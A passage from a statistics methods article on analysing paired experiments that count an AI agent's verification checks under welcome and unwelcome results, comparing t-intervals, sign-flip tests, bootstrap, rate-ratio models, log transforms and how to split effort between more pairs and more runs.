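A common objection to this approach is that its confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent observations follow a nearly normal distribution, and eight pairs are not many. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With one model and 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Intervals for paired comparisons of two models also fell well short of their nominal coverage in small samples.

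A larger multiplier easily solves part of this problem. Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals that use the normal multiplier, 1.96, whatever the sample size. Even with perfectly normal differences, this multiplier gives only about 91% coverage with eight pairs and 88% with five. The larger t-distribution multipliers used so far restore 95% coverage when the differences are normal.

The rest depends on how the data are distributed. The simulations used binary scores, right or wrong, which are especially awkward in small samples. For example, if a model answers every question correctly, the estimated standard error is zero. Counts averaged over several runs rarely cause such severe problems.

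Counts are skewed to the right, but subtracting one version's counts from the other's removes most of the skew because both are skewed in the same direction. Under the planning values, skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution, is about 1 for a single count in either version. For the difference between two five-run means, it is about 0.04 if the true differences are symmetrical. A few pairs with very large effects would break that assumption, and averaging more runs wouldn't make the true differences symmetrical.

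Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the usual formulas become safe, because it depends on the data. They recommend Bayesian intervals for small samples. For counts, these intervals require choosing a distribution, which averaging differences was meant to avoid. Their results are a good reason to distrust the 1.96 multiplier with only a few pairs, but they don't show how well t-intervals work for verification counts, which nobody appears to have tested.

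### Sign-flip tests

A permutation test avoids the normal approximation. If the direction of the result does not affect how much the agent checks its work, the labels "welcome" and "unwelcome" are arbitrary, and swapping them within a pair reverses the sign of that pair's difference. The analyst calculates the average difference for every combination of signs and counts how many of these averages are at least as far from zero as the observed average.

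Eight pairs have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. In the invented data, 20 of these give an average of at least 3 in either direction, so p = 20/256 ≈ 0.078. The corresponding t-test gives p = 0.064. Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

With five pairs, there are only 32 possible combinations of signs. The most extreme result is for all five differences to have the same sign, which can happen in two ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. A five-pair study therefore cannot produce a significant result at the 0.05 level with this test, however large the effect or however many runs each pair has. Six pairs lower the minimum to 0.031.

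Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPlan*, used the test to compare the token totals of coding agents. The FlowPlan method has an agent plan a repair on a diagram of the program's logic before editing the code. They ran each method once per task, on 158 to 218 tasks per benchmark, with two models. Listing every combination of signs would be impossible for so many tasks, so they sampled 200,000 of them at random.

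They made 40 such comparisons and applied the Holm correction, which sets stricter thresholds for the smallest p-values to limit the chance of any false finding. The smallest of the 40 p-values must be below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. After the correction, ten of FlowPlan's twelve reductions in token use were significant. A study of checking would need at least 11 pairs for its smallest possible p-value to fall below that threshold.

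One run per task was enough for a valid test, because the spread of the differences includes the noise between runs. But with only one run per task, we could not tell whether the method helps more on some tasks than others or the runs merely varied.

A sign-flip test is exact if the direction of the result has no effect on how much the agent checks in any pair. If the agent checks more in some pairs and less in others, with an average effect of zero, the test is exact only if the differences are symmetric around zero. With many pairs, it is usually a good approximation even if they are not.

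For a claim about unwelcome results in general, the pair has to remain the unit of analysis. Shuffling individual runs between the two versions of each pair can give a p-value below the five-pair minimum of 0.0625, because three runs of each version allow 20 arrangements per pair and 3.2 million across five pairs. But this tests only whether the direction matters in at least one of these particular pairs. It doesn't allow for effects that vary from pair to pair, so if the average effect were zero and the other planning values held, with five runs of each version, it would give a significant result about 12% of the time when there are many pairs.

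### Resampling by pair

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For a paired study, the analyst draws eight pairs at random from the original eight, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of each pair together, and calculates the average difference. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of these averages as the confidence interval.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that the bootstrap, a test based on the signs of the differences and the direct variance calculation give nearly the same answer for right-or-wrong scores on large sets of questions. With few pairs, they can disagree. In the invented data, the bootstrap interval is roughly 0.5 to 5.5 checks, which excludes zero, whereas the t-interval of −0.2 to 6.2 includes it. The t-interval is more trustworthy here because the bootstrap slightly underestimates the variance in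 small samples and doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

Resampling runs within each chosen pair, as well as resampling the pairs, counts the run-to-run noise almost twice. With five runs of each version and the planning values, this would inflate the estimated variance by about 45%.

### Extreme runs

A more serious objection is that a single extreme run can distort the mean. Suppose the agent had got stuck in a loop during the third unwelcome run of the drug trial and made 77 checks instead of 17. That pair's difference would rise from 4 to 24, and this one run out of 48 would raise the average over all eight pairs from 3 to 5.5.

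However, it would not have made the result look more certain. The standard error would rise from 1.36 to 2.97, and the confidence interval would run from −1.5 to 12.5. The sign-flip p-value would hardly change, falling from 0.078 to 0.070, because the extreme difference appears in every combination of signs, as −24 in half of them. So a single extreme run is more likely to hide an effect than to create a significant one, although it can badly distort the estimated size of the effect.

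Several methods can limit the influence of such runs. The median of the eight differences rises only from 3 to 3.5 when the loop occurs. A trimmed mean, which here leaves out the highest and lowest differences, rises from 3 to 3.8. Dropping the 77-check run lowers the ordinary mean to 2.6.

The median is less sensitive than the mean to large changes in a few runs. Suppose an unwelcome result prompts a long investigation with 20 extra checks in one run in ten and leaves the other nine unchanged. The mean rises by 2 checks, but if the welcome counts follow the planning values, the median rises only from 7 to 8. An agent that occasionally investigates unwelcome results at length, but never welcome ones, is treating them differently, and a method that gives those investigations little weight may miss this.

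The median of the differences also doesn't always equal the difference between the medians. In the table of eight pairs, the median of the differences is 3, but the difference between the two columns' medians is 4. The mean of the differences and the difference between the columns' means are both 3.

The choice between mean and median can reverse the direction of a finding. When Sepidband and colleagues tested one form of FlowPlan on a set of security repairs with Claude Sonnet 5, it reduced the mean token total from 681,000 to 642,000 but raised the median from 459,000 to 503,000. The mean presumably fell despite the higher median because the largest totals shrank. The change in the mean was not statistically significant, so neither figure is strong evidence of a real effect. The researchers had named the mean as their main token measure and reported both.

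If the differences are close to normal, the median is also less precise than the mean, and in large samples it needs about 57% more pairs to achieve the same standard error. Trimming loses less precision, but with eight pairs few can be trimmed, and a pair with a large difference may simply be one in which the agent responds more strongly to the direction of the result.

Dropping individual runs is the riskiest remedy. Imagine a rule that excludes every run with more than 20 checks, applied equally to both versions. If counts follow the negative binomial planning values, with true means of 8 and 10, the rule removes about 2% of the welcome runs and nearly 6% of the unwelcome ones. The true difference shrinks from 2 checks to 1.4. The standard error due to run-to-run noise also falls, but only by about a sixth, so the study becomes less likely to detect the effect. In the example with occasional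 long investigations, the rule would remove the effect almost completely. (A published experiment on the cleanliness of code, examined later, also used an outlier filter.)

It is better to exclude runs based on what went wrong than on how many checks they contain. A run that failed because the server crashed contains little information about how the agent treats unwelcome results, so the researcher can exclude it under a rule written in advance. If the agent repeated the same test 70 times, the run should stay in the data, because the repetition is part of the agent's behaviour even if the checks were useless. A researcher who suspects that such loops have nothing to do with the result can read the transcripts to see whether they happen equally often in both versions.

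The mean therefore seems the best main estimate of how many extra checks an agent makes. Reporting the median difference next to it will show whether the extra checking is typical or comes from a few runs. If large tasks dominate the average because they involve more checking of every kind, the problem is the scale rather than extreme runs. This is the main argument for analysing ratios instead.

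## The case for modelling counts as rates

Averaging the differences gives an extra check the same weight in every task. In the eight invented pairs, the software speed test went from 3 checks to 5 and the air quality task from 14 to 16, so each contributes a difference of 2. An analyst who models counts as rates divides instead of subtracting, and reports a rate ratio of 1.67 for the speed test and 1.14 for the air quality task.

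Checking may well change in proportion, because each intermediate result gives the agent a chance to check. Suppose an agent checks each intermediate result with probability 0.4 when the overall finding is welcome and 0.5 when it is unwelcome. The expected number of checks then rises from 2 to 2.5 in a task with 5 intermediate results, from 8 to 10 in a task with 20, and from 40 to 50 in a task with 100. The differences are 0.5, 2 and 10 checks, but the rate ratio is always 1.25. Comparing differences would make the agent's response look very different across the three tasks, even though it follows the same rule in each.

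A constant difference is also sometimes impossible because counts cannot be negative. An agent that makes 3 fewer checks in the unwelcome version of a 16-check task can't make 3 fewer in a task where it makes only 2. A constant ratio never produces a negative count.

The statistical argument is about noise. With α = 0.25 (the measure of how much the rate of checking varies between runs), the run-to-run variance is 8 at a mean of 4 checks and 440 at a mean of 40. A simple average of differences gives both tasks equal weight, so noise from the largest tasks swamps everything else. On a logarithmic scale the noise is much more even. The variance of the logarithm of a *K*-run mean is approximately

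$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{\mu} + \alpha\right),$$

which with five runs is 0.10 at a mean of 4 and 0.055 at a mean of 40.

Suppose a study has ten pairs, with five runs of each version and a true rate ratio of 1.25 in every pair. The welcome mean is 4 in five pairs and 40 in the other five. The expected average difference is 5.5 checks with a standard error of about 3.7, which puts it 1.5 standard errors from zero. The expected average log ratio is 0.22 with a standard error of 0.12, which puts it 1.8 standard errors from zero. An analyst using differences would need about 50% more pairs to reach 1.8 standard errors.

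### The conditional test of two Poisson counts

Przyborowski and Wilenski published a simple test of a rate ratio in 1940. As Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, explain, it relies on a convenient property of the Poisson distribution. Let *W* and *U* be the total numbers of checks in the welcome and unwelcome versions of one pair, with equal numbers of runs, and let *R* be the rate ratio. If both totals are Poisson and together come to *n*, then *U* has a binomial distribution with

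$$p = \frac{R}{1+R}.$$

If the version makes no difference, *p* is one half, as if a fair coin toss assigned each of the *n* checks to one version or the other. The unknown general level of checking no longer affects the comparison.

In Przyborowski and Wilenski's example, a clover buyer found no grains of a weed called dodder in a sample taken before shipping and three in a sample taken on arrival. If the rate of dodder had not changed, each grain would have been equally likely to turn up in either sample, so the chance of all three turning up in the same one is 2 in 8, or p = 0.25.

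Krishnamoorthy and Thomson show that the test is conservative, meaning it gives false findings less often than its stated rate. They propose an alternative that doesn't treat the combined total as fixed. It estimates a common rate from the data, then calculates how often two Poisson counts with that rate would differ by at least as much as the observed counts, relative to their estimated standard error. For the clover, this gives p = 0.088. The choice of test matters mainly when totals are small. With true means of 10 and 8 per run, reaching 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level takes 29 runs of each version with the conditional test and 28 with the alternative.

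Those means happen to be the planning values. Suppose an agent makes 80 checks in ten welcome runs and 100 checks in ten unwelcome runs of one pair. The estimated Poisson variance of the difference is 80 + 100, and

$$z = \frac{100 - 80}{\sqrt{180}} \approx 1.49.$$

The two-sided p-value is about 0.14, or 0.16 with the exact binomial calculation. Neither is significant, though a researcher might call the result suggestive and run a few more. With α = 0.25, however, the run-to-run variances are 24 and 35 rather than 8 and 10, and

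$$z = \frac{100 - 80}{\sqrt{10 \times 24 + 10 \times 35}} \approx 0.82,$$

for a p-value of about 0.41. The required number of runs changes as well, from 29 of each version to more than 90.

The test assumes that runs are independent, that every run of a version has the same underlying rate, and that counts follow a Poisson distribution at that rate. If these assumptions held in every pair, the analyst could also add the totals across pairs. The eight invented pairs have 216 checks in the welcome versions and 288 in the unwelcome ones, which gives p ≈ 0.001. The sign-flip test, which makes none of these assumptions, gave p = 0.078 for the same data. Most of the apparent certainty in the pooled result comes from treating every check as a separate piece of evidence.

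### A negative binomial model with a term for each pair

A negative binomial mixed model keeps the ratio and drops the Poisson assumption. For pair *i*, let *x* be 0 in the welcome version and 1 in the unwelcome version. Each run's count then has a negative binomial distribution, with an expected value μ given by

$$\log \mu = c_i + (\beta + b_i)\,x.$$

The term $c_i$ is pair $i$'s level of checking on the log scale. The rate ratio in a typical pair is $e^\beta$, and $b_i$ lets the ratio vary between pairs. Analysts usually assume that $c_i$ and $b_i$ are normally distributed and that α is the same in every pair.

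The term $b_i$ is easy to leave out. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, specifies a negative binomial mixed model for repeated queries. Its formula allows the level of the counts to vary between prompts, but not the size of the effect. Omitting that variation in a study of checking would be the same error as analysing 100 runs as 100 independent observations.

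The reanalysis in *The Dice Roll Method* used a simpler negative binomial model with α fixed at 1. At a mean of 8 checks, this implies a variance of 72, three times the variance assumed in planning. Fixing α is tolerable only if the analyst calculates standard errors from the observed spread between clusters, because those standard errors don't depend on α being right.

There is some evidence for the gamma distribution that the negative binomial uses for rates. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows close gamma fits to the lengths, in tokens, of solutions that two small models generated for individual maths problems. A third model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, produced two separate clusters of lengths instead. An agent that switches between a quick and a thorough strategy could do the same with its checks, and a single negative binomial would then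 describe them poorly. (These were short written solutions, so they are only loosely relevant to agents.)

Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, fitted models of this kind to data from a paired experiment in which seven language models edited 36 programs. The requested changes came either as a plain list or as comments attached to quoted lines of code, with 13 runs of each format per task. His token-count models gave each task its own level and effect. The models' error assumptions failed even with the negative binomial distribution, so he treated their p-values as rough checks and based his conclusions on permutation tests with one value per task. The two approaches led to the same decision in 80 of 89 comparisons.

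In a small study, the negative binomial mixed model seems useful mainly for describing the data fully, including how much the ratio varies between pairs, and for simulating a planned experiment. Its confidence interval for the average effect depends on the distribution of $b_i$, and eight pairs give very little information about that distribution.

### Poisson regression with pair effects

An analyst can model a ratio without believing in any particular distribution. Poisson regression with pair effects gives each pair its own constant and assumes a common rate ratio:

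$$E[\text{count}] = e^{c_i + \beta x}.$$

*Distribution-free estimation of some nonlinear panel data models* (Wooldridge, 1999) showed that the estimate of β is consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as the number of pairs grows. This requires only that the formula for the mean is right, so the counts can be overdispersed, have excess zeros or depend on each other within a pair. The name "Poisson" refers only to the equations that produce the estimate.

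The usual Poisson standard errors are still too small for overdispersed counts. Clustering by pair replaces them with standard errors calculated from how far each pair departs from the common ratio. Wright's *Poisson Fixed Effects Robust* provides R software for these errors and a test of the formula for the mean. The cluster has to match the unit of inference, so a paired study of checking should cluster by pair. *Style over Story* (2025), which examined the narrative preferences of language models, had several counts from each run and clustered its Poisson models by run.

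When every pair has the same number of runs of each version, the estimate has a very simple form. Within each pair, as in the conditional test, the unwelcome total $U_i$ is treated as binomial given the pair's combined total, and the constant $c_i$ disappears. The log-likelihood is then

$$\sum_i \left[\,U_i \log\frac{R}{1+R} + W_i \log\frac{1}{1+R}\,\right].$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

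$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i U_i}{\sum_i W_i},$$

the ratio of sums. Adding a constant for each pair therefore makes no difference to the estimate, which is the same as if the analyst had ignored the pairs and divided one grand total by the other. The pairing matters for the standard error. With *P* pairs and the usual small-sample correction, this is

$$SE(\log \hat R) = \sqrt{\frac{P}{P-1}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (U_i - \hat R\, W_i)^2}}{\sum_i U_i}.$$

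For the eight invented pairs, the ratio of sums is 96/72 = 1.33, and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.127. The alternative that weights pairs equally is the geometric mean ratio, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the pairs' ratios and exponentiating the result. The intervals below use the t-multiplier for eight pairs.

| Summary of the eight pairs | Estimate | 95% interval | p-value |
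|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 3 checks | −0.2 to 6.2 | 0.06 |
| Ratio of sums | 1.33 | 0.99 to 1.80 | 0.06 |
| Geometric mean ratio | 1.41 | 1.05 to 1.89 | 0.03 |

The mean difference and the ratio of sums give almost the same result, while the geometric mean ratio is significant at the 0.05 level. The main reason is that the largest task, the factory sensors, went in the opposite direction, from 16 checks to 13. This is the largest decrease in the table but a modest one in proportion. A researcher who calculated all three measures and reported only the geometric mean ratio would be choosing the result as well as the scale.

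### When differences and ratios disagree

The summaries can even point in opposite directions. Suppose one pair goes from 2 checks to 4 in the unwelcome version, and another goes from 40 to 36. The mean difference is (2 − 4)/2 = −1 check, and the ratio of sums is 40/42 ≈ 0.95. The two pairs' own ratios are 2 and 0.9, and their geometric mean is √1.8 ≈ 1.34. The agent therefore checks about 5% less in the unwelcome versions by the ratio of sums, but about 34% more by the geometric mean.

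The mean difference and the ratio of sums always agree on direction because both compare the same totals. Dividing the mean difference by the mean welcome count, 21, and adding 1 gives the ratio of sums. Switching from a paired t-test to Poisson regression therefore changes the result less than many analysts expect. The result depends on whether the analysis gives equal weight to each check or to each pair.

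A negative binomial regression that assumes one ratio for both pairs, with α = 0.25, gives an estimate of about 1.16 if the four numbers are averages over many runs. The larger pair gets more weight, though far less than its share of the checks, and the exact weight depends on α. This makes it hard to say what the estimate is an average of, unless the true ratio is the same for every pair.

Similarly, in Lamberti's experiment, attaching comments to the code led Claude Opus to use 6.9% more total tokens on the typical task, by the geometric mean, but 1.7% fewer across all tasks together, though the 1.7% fall was not statistically significant. The change in format raised typical token use by 21.2% on the shorter programs and lowered it by 5.7% on the longer ones, which account for most of the total. Lamberti reports both figures because they measure different things, and treats the typical-task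 figure as primary because that comparison was preregistered.

The same reasoning applies to checking. Someone who wants to know how much extra checking an agent will do across a workload needs the ratio of sums or the mean difference, calculated from pairs that resemble that workload. Someone testing whether agents generally respond to unwelcome results has less reason to let one enormous task outweigh several small ones, since a task's size is little evidence of how representative it is. The geometric mean ratio suits that question better, provided that each pair has enough checks for its ratio to be meaningful. It gives a pair that goes from 1 check to 2 the same influence as a pair that goes from 50 to 100.

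A published experiment on code cleanliness, examined later, has real command counts on which the two scales disagree.

### Logarithms with zeros

The geometric mean ratio fails when a pair has no checks in one version, because zero has no logarithm. Many analysts therefore add 1 to every run's count before taking logarithms. This long-standing practice has several serious problems.

O'Hara and Kotze (2010) ran simulations in which linear models of transformed counts performed very badly, in both bias and accuracy, compared with models designed for counts. Morrissey and Ruxton (2020), in *Revisiting advice on the analysis of count data*, repeated the simulations and found that the poor results arose mainly because the linear models estimated the mean of the transformed counts, while O'Hara and Kotze had compared the estimates with the logarithm of the mean count. Much of the apparent bias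 was therefore the difference between these two quantities rather than estimation error.

That defence doesn't help an analyst who wants to compare means. Suppose half the welcome runs of a task have 2 checks and half have 14, while every unwelcome run has 7. The mean falls from 8 in the welcome version to 7 in the unwelcome one, but the mean of log(count + 1) rises, and converting that rise back suggests about 19% more checking in the unwelcome version. This happens because, for a given mean count, the mean of the logs is lower when the counts vary more, and the welcome runs vary more. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that regressions on log(count + 1) can have the wrong sign in expectation. They recommend Poisson regression with fixed effects, of which the pair effects above are one kind.

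Zeros cause a further problem, which Chen and Roth (2022) analyse in *Logs with zeros?*. Analysts often add 1 before taking logs, because log 0 is undefined, but the estimated effect then depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose an agent uses either no tokens or 8,000 tokens on verification, and skips verification in a fifth of welcome runs and in no unwelcome runs. Its average is then 6,400 tokens in welcome runs and 8,000 in unwelcome runs, an increase of 25%. If the analyst measures tokens in thousands, the difference in the mean of log(tokens + 1) is 0.2 × log 9 ≈ 0.44, which looks like an increase of about 55%. If the analyst measures single tokens, the difference is 0.2 × log 8,001 ≈ 1.80, which looks like an increase of about 500%.

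Chen and Roth prove that whenever a treatment changes the probability of a zero on average, rescaling the units can produce an effect of any size. Replacing the 1 with another constant doesn't help, because it is equivalent to changing the units. Chen and Roth also re-estimated effects from ten published economics papers that used a similar transformation. In five of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as in converting dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than 100%.

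The difficulty arises because a change from no checks to some checks cannot be expressed as a percentage. Chen and Roth show that when zeros are possible, no measure of an effect can simultaneously be an average of individual effects, be independent of units, and be calculable from the separate distributions of the two versions. The ratio of sums lacks the first property but does not depend on units, so in the token example it is 1.25 whichever unit is used. Alternatively, an analyst can report the probability of any checking separately from the amount, as in a hurdle model, or explicitly choose how much weight to give a change from zero checks to one.

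Taking logarithms still has some merit. Ives (2015) argues that whether to transform counts depends on the question, and that the most common question in ecology is whether the outcome depends on some variable. If the version has no effect on how an agent checks, it has no effect on log(count + 1) either, so a permutation test on the transformed counts is valid. However, the test can't give the size of the effect in checks or per cent.

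Logarithms also suit token totals, which are never close to zero. In Lamberti's data, the skewness of output tokens in individual runs ranged from 0.73 to 7.64 for six of the seven models. After the log transformation, it was between −1.09 and 0.79 for all seven. Adding 1 to a total of several thousand is harmless. For verification counts, it is safer to average the runs of each version before taking logarithms, because the averages will seldom be zero. If some are, the analyst should use the ratio of sums rather than add a constant or drop the pair.

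### Dividing by length or by opportunities to check

So far, a rate has meant checks per run. Some analysts prefer checks per tool call, or per thousand tokens, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to check. In a Poisson or negative binomial regression, they do this by adding the logarithm of the run's length to the formula, with a coefficient fixed at 1.

Modelling counts as rates can prevent a difference in run length from being mistaken for a difference in suspicion. Suppose an agent makes a check in one of every five calls, whatever the result. A finding of harm, the unwelcome result, requires a longer write-up, so that version takes 50 calls instead of 40. The agent then makes 10 checks instead of 8. The ratio of checks per run is 1.25, even though the agent is no more suspicious of the unwelcome result. Checks per call are 0.20 in both versions, which describes its behaviour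 correctly.

Now suppose the agent does become suspicious of the unwelcome result. Its suspicion leads it to make 2 more checks and 12 other calls to draw new plots and explore subgroups. The welcome version has 8 checks in 40 calls and the unwelcome version has 10 in 54. Checks per call fall from 0.20 to about 0.19, so the agent seems to scrutinise the unwelcome result less, even though it made more checks. Dividing by run length hides the effect because the suspicion also lengthened the run. Even if the agent added only the 2 checks, the run would grow to 42 calls, and the ratio of unwelcome to welcome would be 1.19 for checks per call, compared with 1.25 for the number of checks.

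The raw counts are 8 and 10 in both stories, so they can't show which is true. Dividing by length assumes the first story, so the count per run is the safer main measure. It gives the version's total effect on checking, however that effect comes about. Checks per call can be reported alongside it to describe how the agent spent its effort.

The number of opportunities to check is a better denominator if the researcher can fix it in advance. In the drug trial, the list of opportunities might include the coding of the treatment labels, the units of blood pressure and the missing values. Both versions have the same list, so the denominator cancels from the ratio within a pair. Dividing is still useful for averaging differences, because one extra check in a task with 5 opportunities then counts for more than one in a task with 100. But if the researcher counts opportunities from the transcript,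 for example as the number of intermediate results the agent produced, the version can affect the denominator, just as it can affect length.

Work done before the first estimate doesn't have this problem, because it can't be a reaction to the result. An analyst can include the number of calls made before it as an ordinary predictor of the later count, which will reduce the noise if runs with more early calls also tend to have higher later counts.

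### What would favour a constant difference or a constant ratio

The choice of scale is partly empirical. On a plot with each pair's welcome mean on the horizontal axis and its unwelcome mean on the vertical axis, a constant difference produces a line parallel to the diagonal, while a constant ratio produces a line through the origin whose slope is the ratio.

Noise makes the fitted line in this plot too flat, because a pair's unusually high welcome mean is partly luck, which its unwelcome mean won't share. *CARE-PO* (2026), which trained agents to make fewer tool calls, shows one way to deal with this. It related the number of calls on each question to the number in a separate run of the original model. As a baseline, a further run of the original model had a slope of 0.91, while the two trained versions had slopes of 0.22 and 0.26.

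The reduction in calls was clearly larger on questions that had needed many. If training had removed a constant number of calls from every question, the trained slopes would also have been about 0.91. The pattern fits a proportional cut, although the slopes alone don't show whether the lines pass through zero. For one trained version, more than half of the reduction came from runs that would otherwise have continued to the call limit, so the pattern may be due as much to removing endless loops as to a general proportional change.

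A study of checking could use this method by setting aside some welcome runs for the horizontal axis. It would also need tasks of very different sizes. With welcome means of 4 and 40 and a true ratio of 1.25, the expected differences are 1 check in small pairs and 10 in large ones. If α is 0.25 and each version has five runs, detecting that these differences are unequal with 80% power would take about 22 pairs of each size. Data from eight or ten pairs will rarely show which scale is right, and an analyst who picks the one that fits best will mostly be fitting noise.

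## More runs per pair or more pairs

Eight or ten pairs give only a rough estimate of an effect on either scale, so most studies of checking need more data. A researcher can get it by running the existing pairs more times, or by building more pairs and running each one fewer times. The better choice depends on how much the effect varies between pairs, how much time and money it takes to build a pair, and whether the conclusion is about these particular tasks or about tasks in general.

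### The case for more runs

Good pairs are hard to make. For the drug trial, someone has to find a suitable data file, swap the labels, and confirm that the swap changes nothing else an agent might react to. If they rush, the unwelcome versions may end up messier or harder, and adding more pairs with the same fault doesn't remove the bias. Running a carefully checked pair again takes only computing time.

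Single runs also mislead about individual tasks, as Jarmak found when a large gap disappeared after the runs were repeated. Counts from single runs are at least as misleading. Under the planning values, comparing one run of each version gets the direction of the difference wrong nearly 40% of the time.

Repeated runs also show what single runs can't, such as the run-to-run variance, the share of runs with no checks, and whether the agent switches between a quick and a thorough strategy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) relies heavily on repetition, with 52 runs for each pairing of coding agent and model on a single task. It measures a continuous property of the finished software instead of pass or fail.

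### The case for more pairs

We learn almost nothing about other tasks from further runs of the drug trial. Experimental psychologists have the same problem when participants respond to a set of stimuli, such as words or pictures. With too few stimuli, adding participants raises statistical power only up to a limit below 100%. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original. In a study of checking, the pairs are the stimuli, so a second team that reruns the same eight pairs will learn whether the finding holds for those pairs but little about whether it holds for others.

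Using more pairs is also more efficient if building them takes no time or money. With *P* pairs and *K* runs of each version, the variance of the average difference is (τ² + *S*/*K*)/*P*, as before. If the total number of runs is fixed, so is *P* × *K*. The part of the variance due to run-to-run noise, *S*/(*PK*), therefore stays the same however the researcher divides the runs, while the other part, τ²/*P*, shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

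Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use this argument to recommend more test questions with fewer trials of each. In their example, 100 questions with 4 trials each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 trials each. The example assumes that results vary far more between questions than between trials of the same question. In the planning values for checks, the noise between runs is larger than the effect variance, but 100 pairs with 4 runs of each version still have a standard error 52% lower than 10 pairs with 40.

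*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so its method adds questions first. When no more questions are available, it varies the wording of the prompt instead of repeating identical calls. A researcher who can't build more pairs could likewise reword the instructions for each repetition, using the same wording in both versions. The average would then depend less on one phrasing, although rewording the drug trial task doesn't create a new task.

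### How many pairs the planning example needs

Suppose the true average difference is 2 checks, τ² is 9 and *S* is 59, and the researcher wants 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The observed difference has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For it to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. Setting the true difference δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of pairs gives

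$$P = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\tau^2 + S/K)}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,(9 + 59/K)}{4}.$$

| Runs of each version | Pairs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 268 |
| 3 | 57 | 342 |
| 5 | 41 | 410 |
| 10 | 30 | 600 |

Even with unlimited runs per pair, the study would still need 18 pairs, because τ² alone sets that minimum. These figures use the normal approximation. A t-test needs about two more pairs in each case, for example 43 instead of 41 with five runs of each version.

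An analyst who assumed Poisson counts would put *S* at 18 instead of 59 and plan for 25 pairs with five runs of each version. If the planning values are right, that study would have about 59% power. The size of the effect matters even more than the variance, because the formula squares it. Detecting an average difference of 1 check instead of 2 would take 164 pairs.

Concentrating on one task saves few runs. To detect a true difference of 2 checks in the drug trial alone, a researcher would need 116 runs of each version, or 232 in total. Running each version once in 134 pairs takes 268 runs, 36 more, and lets the researcher draw a conclusion about the average effect across tasks of that kind.

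The minimum of 18 pairs applies only if the conclusion is meant to cover tasks outside the study. If a company wants to know whether its agent checks more in the unwelcome versions of ten particular tasks, τ² drops out of the formula, and 12 runs of each version are enough. With the same ten pairs, a test of whether the agent checks more in unwelcome versions of tasks in general would have at most about 56% power, even with unlimited runs.

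Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, show that the correct width of a confidence interval depends on the intended conclusion. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. If an analyst treats the 495 runs of one model under one prompt as independent, the confidence interval is about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99. It is too wide for the second claim because the analyst has counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise between runs.

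### What a pair costs

Let one pair cost $c_p$ to build and validate, and let one run cost $c_r$. A study then costs *P*($c_p$ + 2*K*$c_r$), since each pair has two versions. The number of pairs needed is proportional to τ² + *S*/*K*, so the cheapest design minimises

$$\left(\tau^2 + \frac{S}{K}\right)(c_p + 2Kc_r) = \tau^2 c_p + 2Sc_r + 2K\tau^2 c_r + \frac{S c_p}{K}.$$

Only the last two terms depend on *K*. One grows with it and the other shrinks, and setting the derivative to zero gives

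$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{S}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{2c_r}}.$$

With the planning values, the best *K* is about 8 when a pair takes as many resources as 20 runs, and between 2 and 3 when it takes as many as 2 runs. The table gives the total resources needed to reach 80% power, measured in runs.

| Runs of each version | Pairs | Cost if a pair costs 2 runs | Cost if a pair costs 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
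| 1 | 134 | 536 | 2,948 |
| 3 | 57 | 456 | 1,482 |
| 5 | 41 | 492 | 1,230 |
| 8 | 33 | 594 | 1,188 |
| 10 | 30 | 660 | 1,200 |

Using five runs of each version costs at most 8% more than the cheapest design in either column. This is useful because researchers won't know the costs or variances precisely in advance. Of the designs in the table, only a single run of each version can be very expensive.

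Zhou and colleagues derived the same formula for a single version, without the factor of 2, and also found that precision changes little near the optimum. On their programming problems, five runs would be optimal only if a problem took as many resources as about 88 model responses. With the planning values for checks, five runs are optimal when a pair takes as many resources as about 8 runs, because the noise between runs is much larger relative to τ² and repetition therefore improves precision more.

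Adding runs therefore makes the most sense when pairs take skilled labour to build. If a pair takes two days to build and a run costs a few dollars, the pair could easily cost as much as 200 runs. The best design would then have about 26 runs of each version but still need 23 pairs. For a general claim, expensive pairs can justify more repetition, but not a study of only six or eight pairs, unless the expected effect is much larger than 2 checks or varies much less between pairs than assumed here.

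### Evidence from large sets of repeated runs

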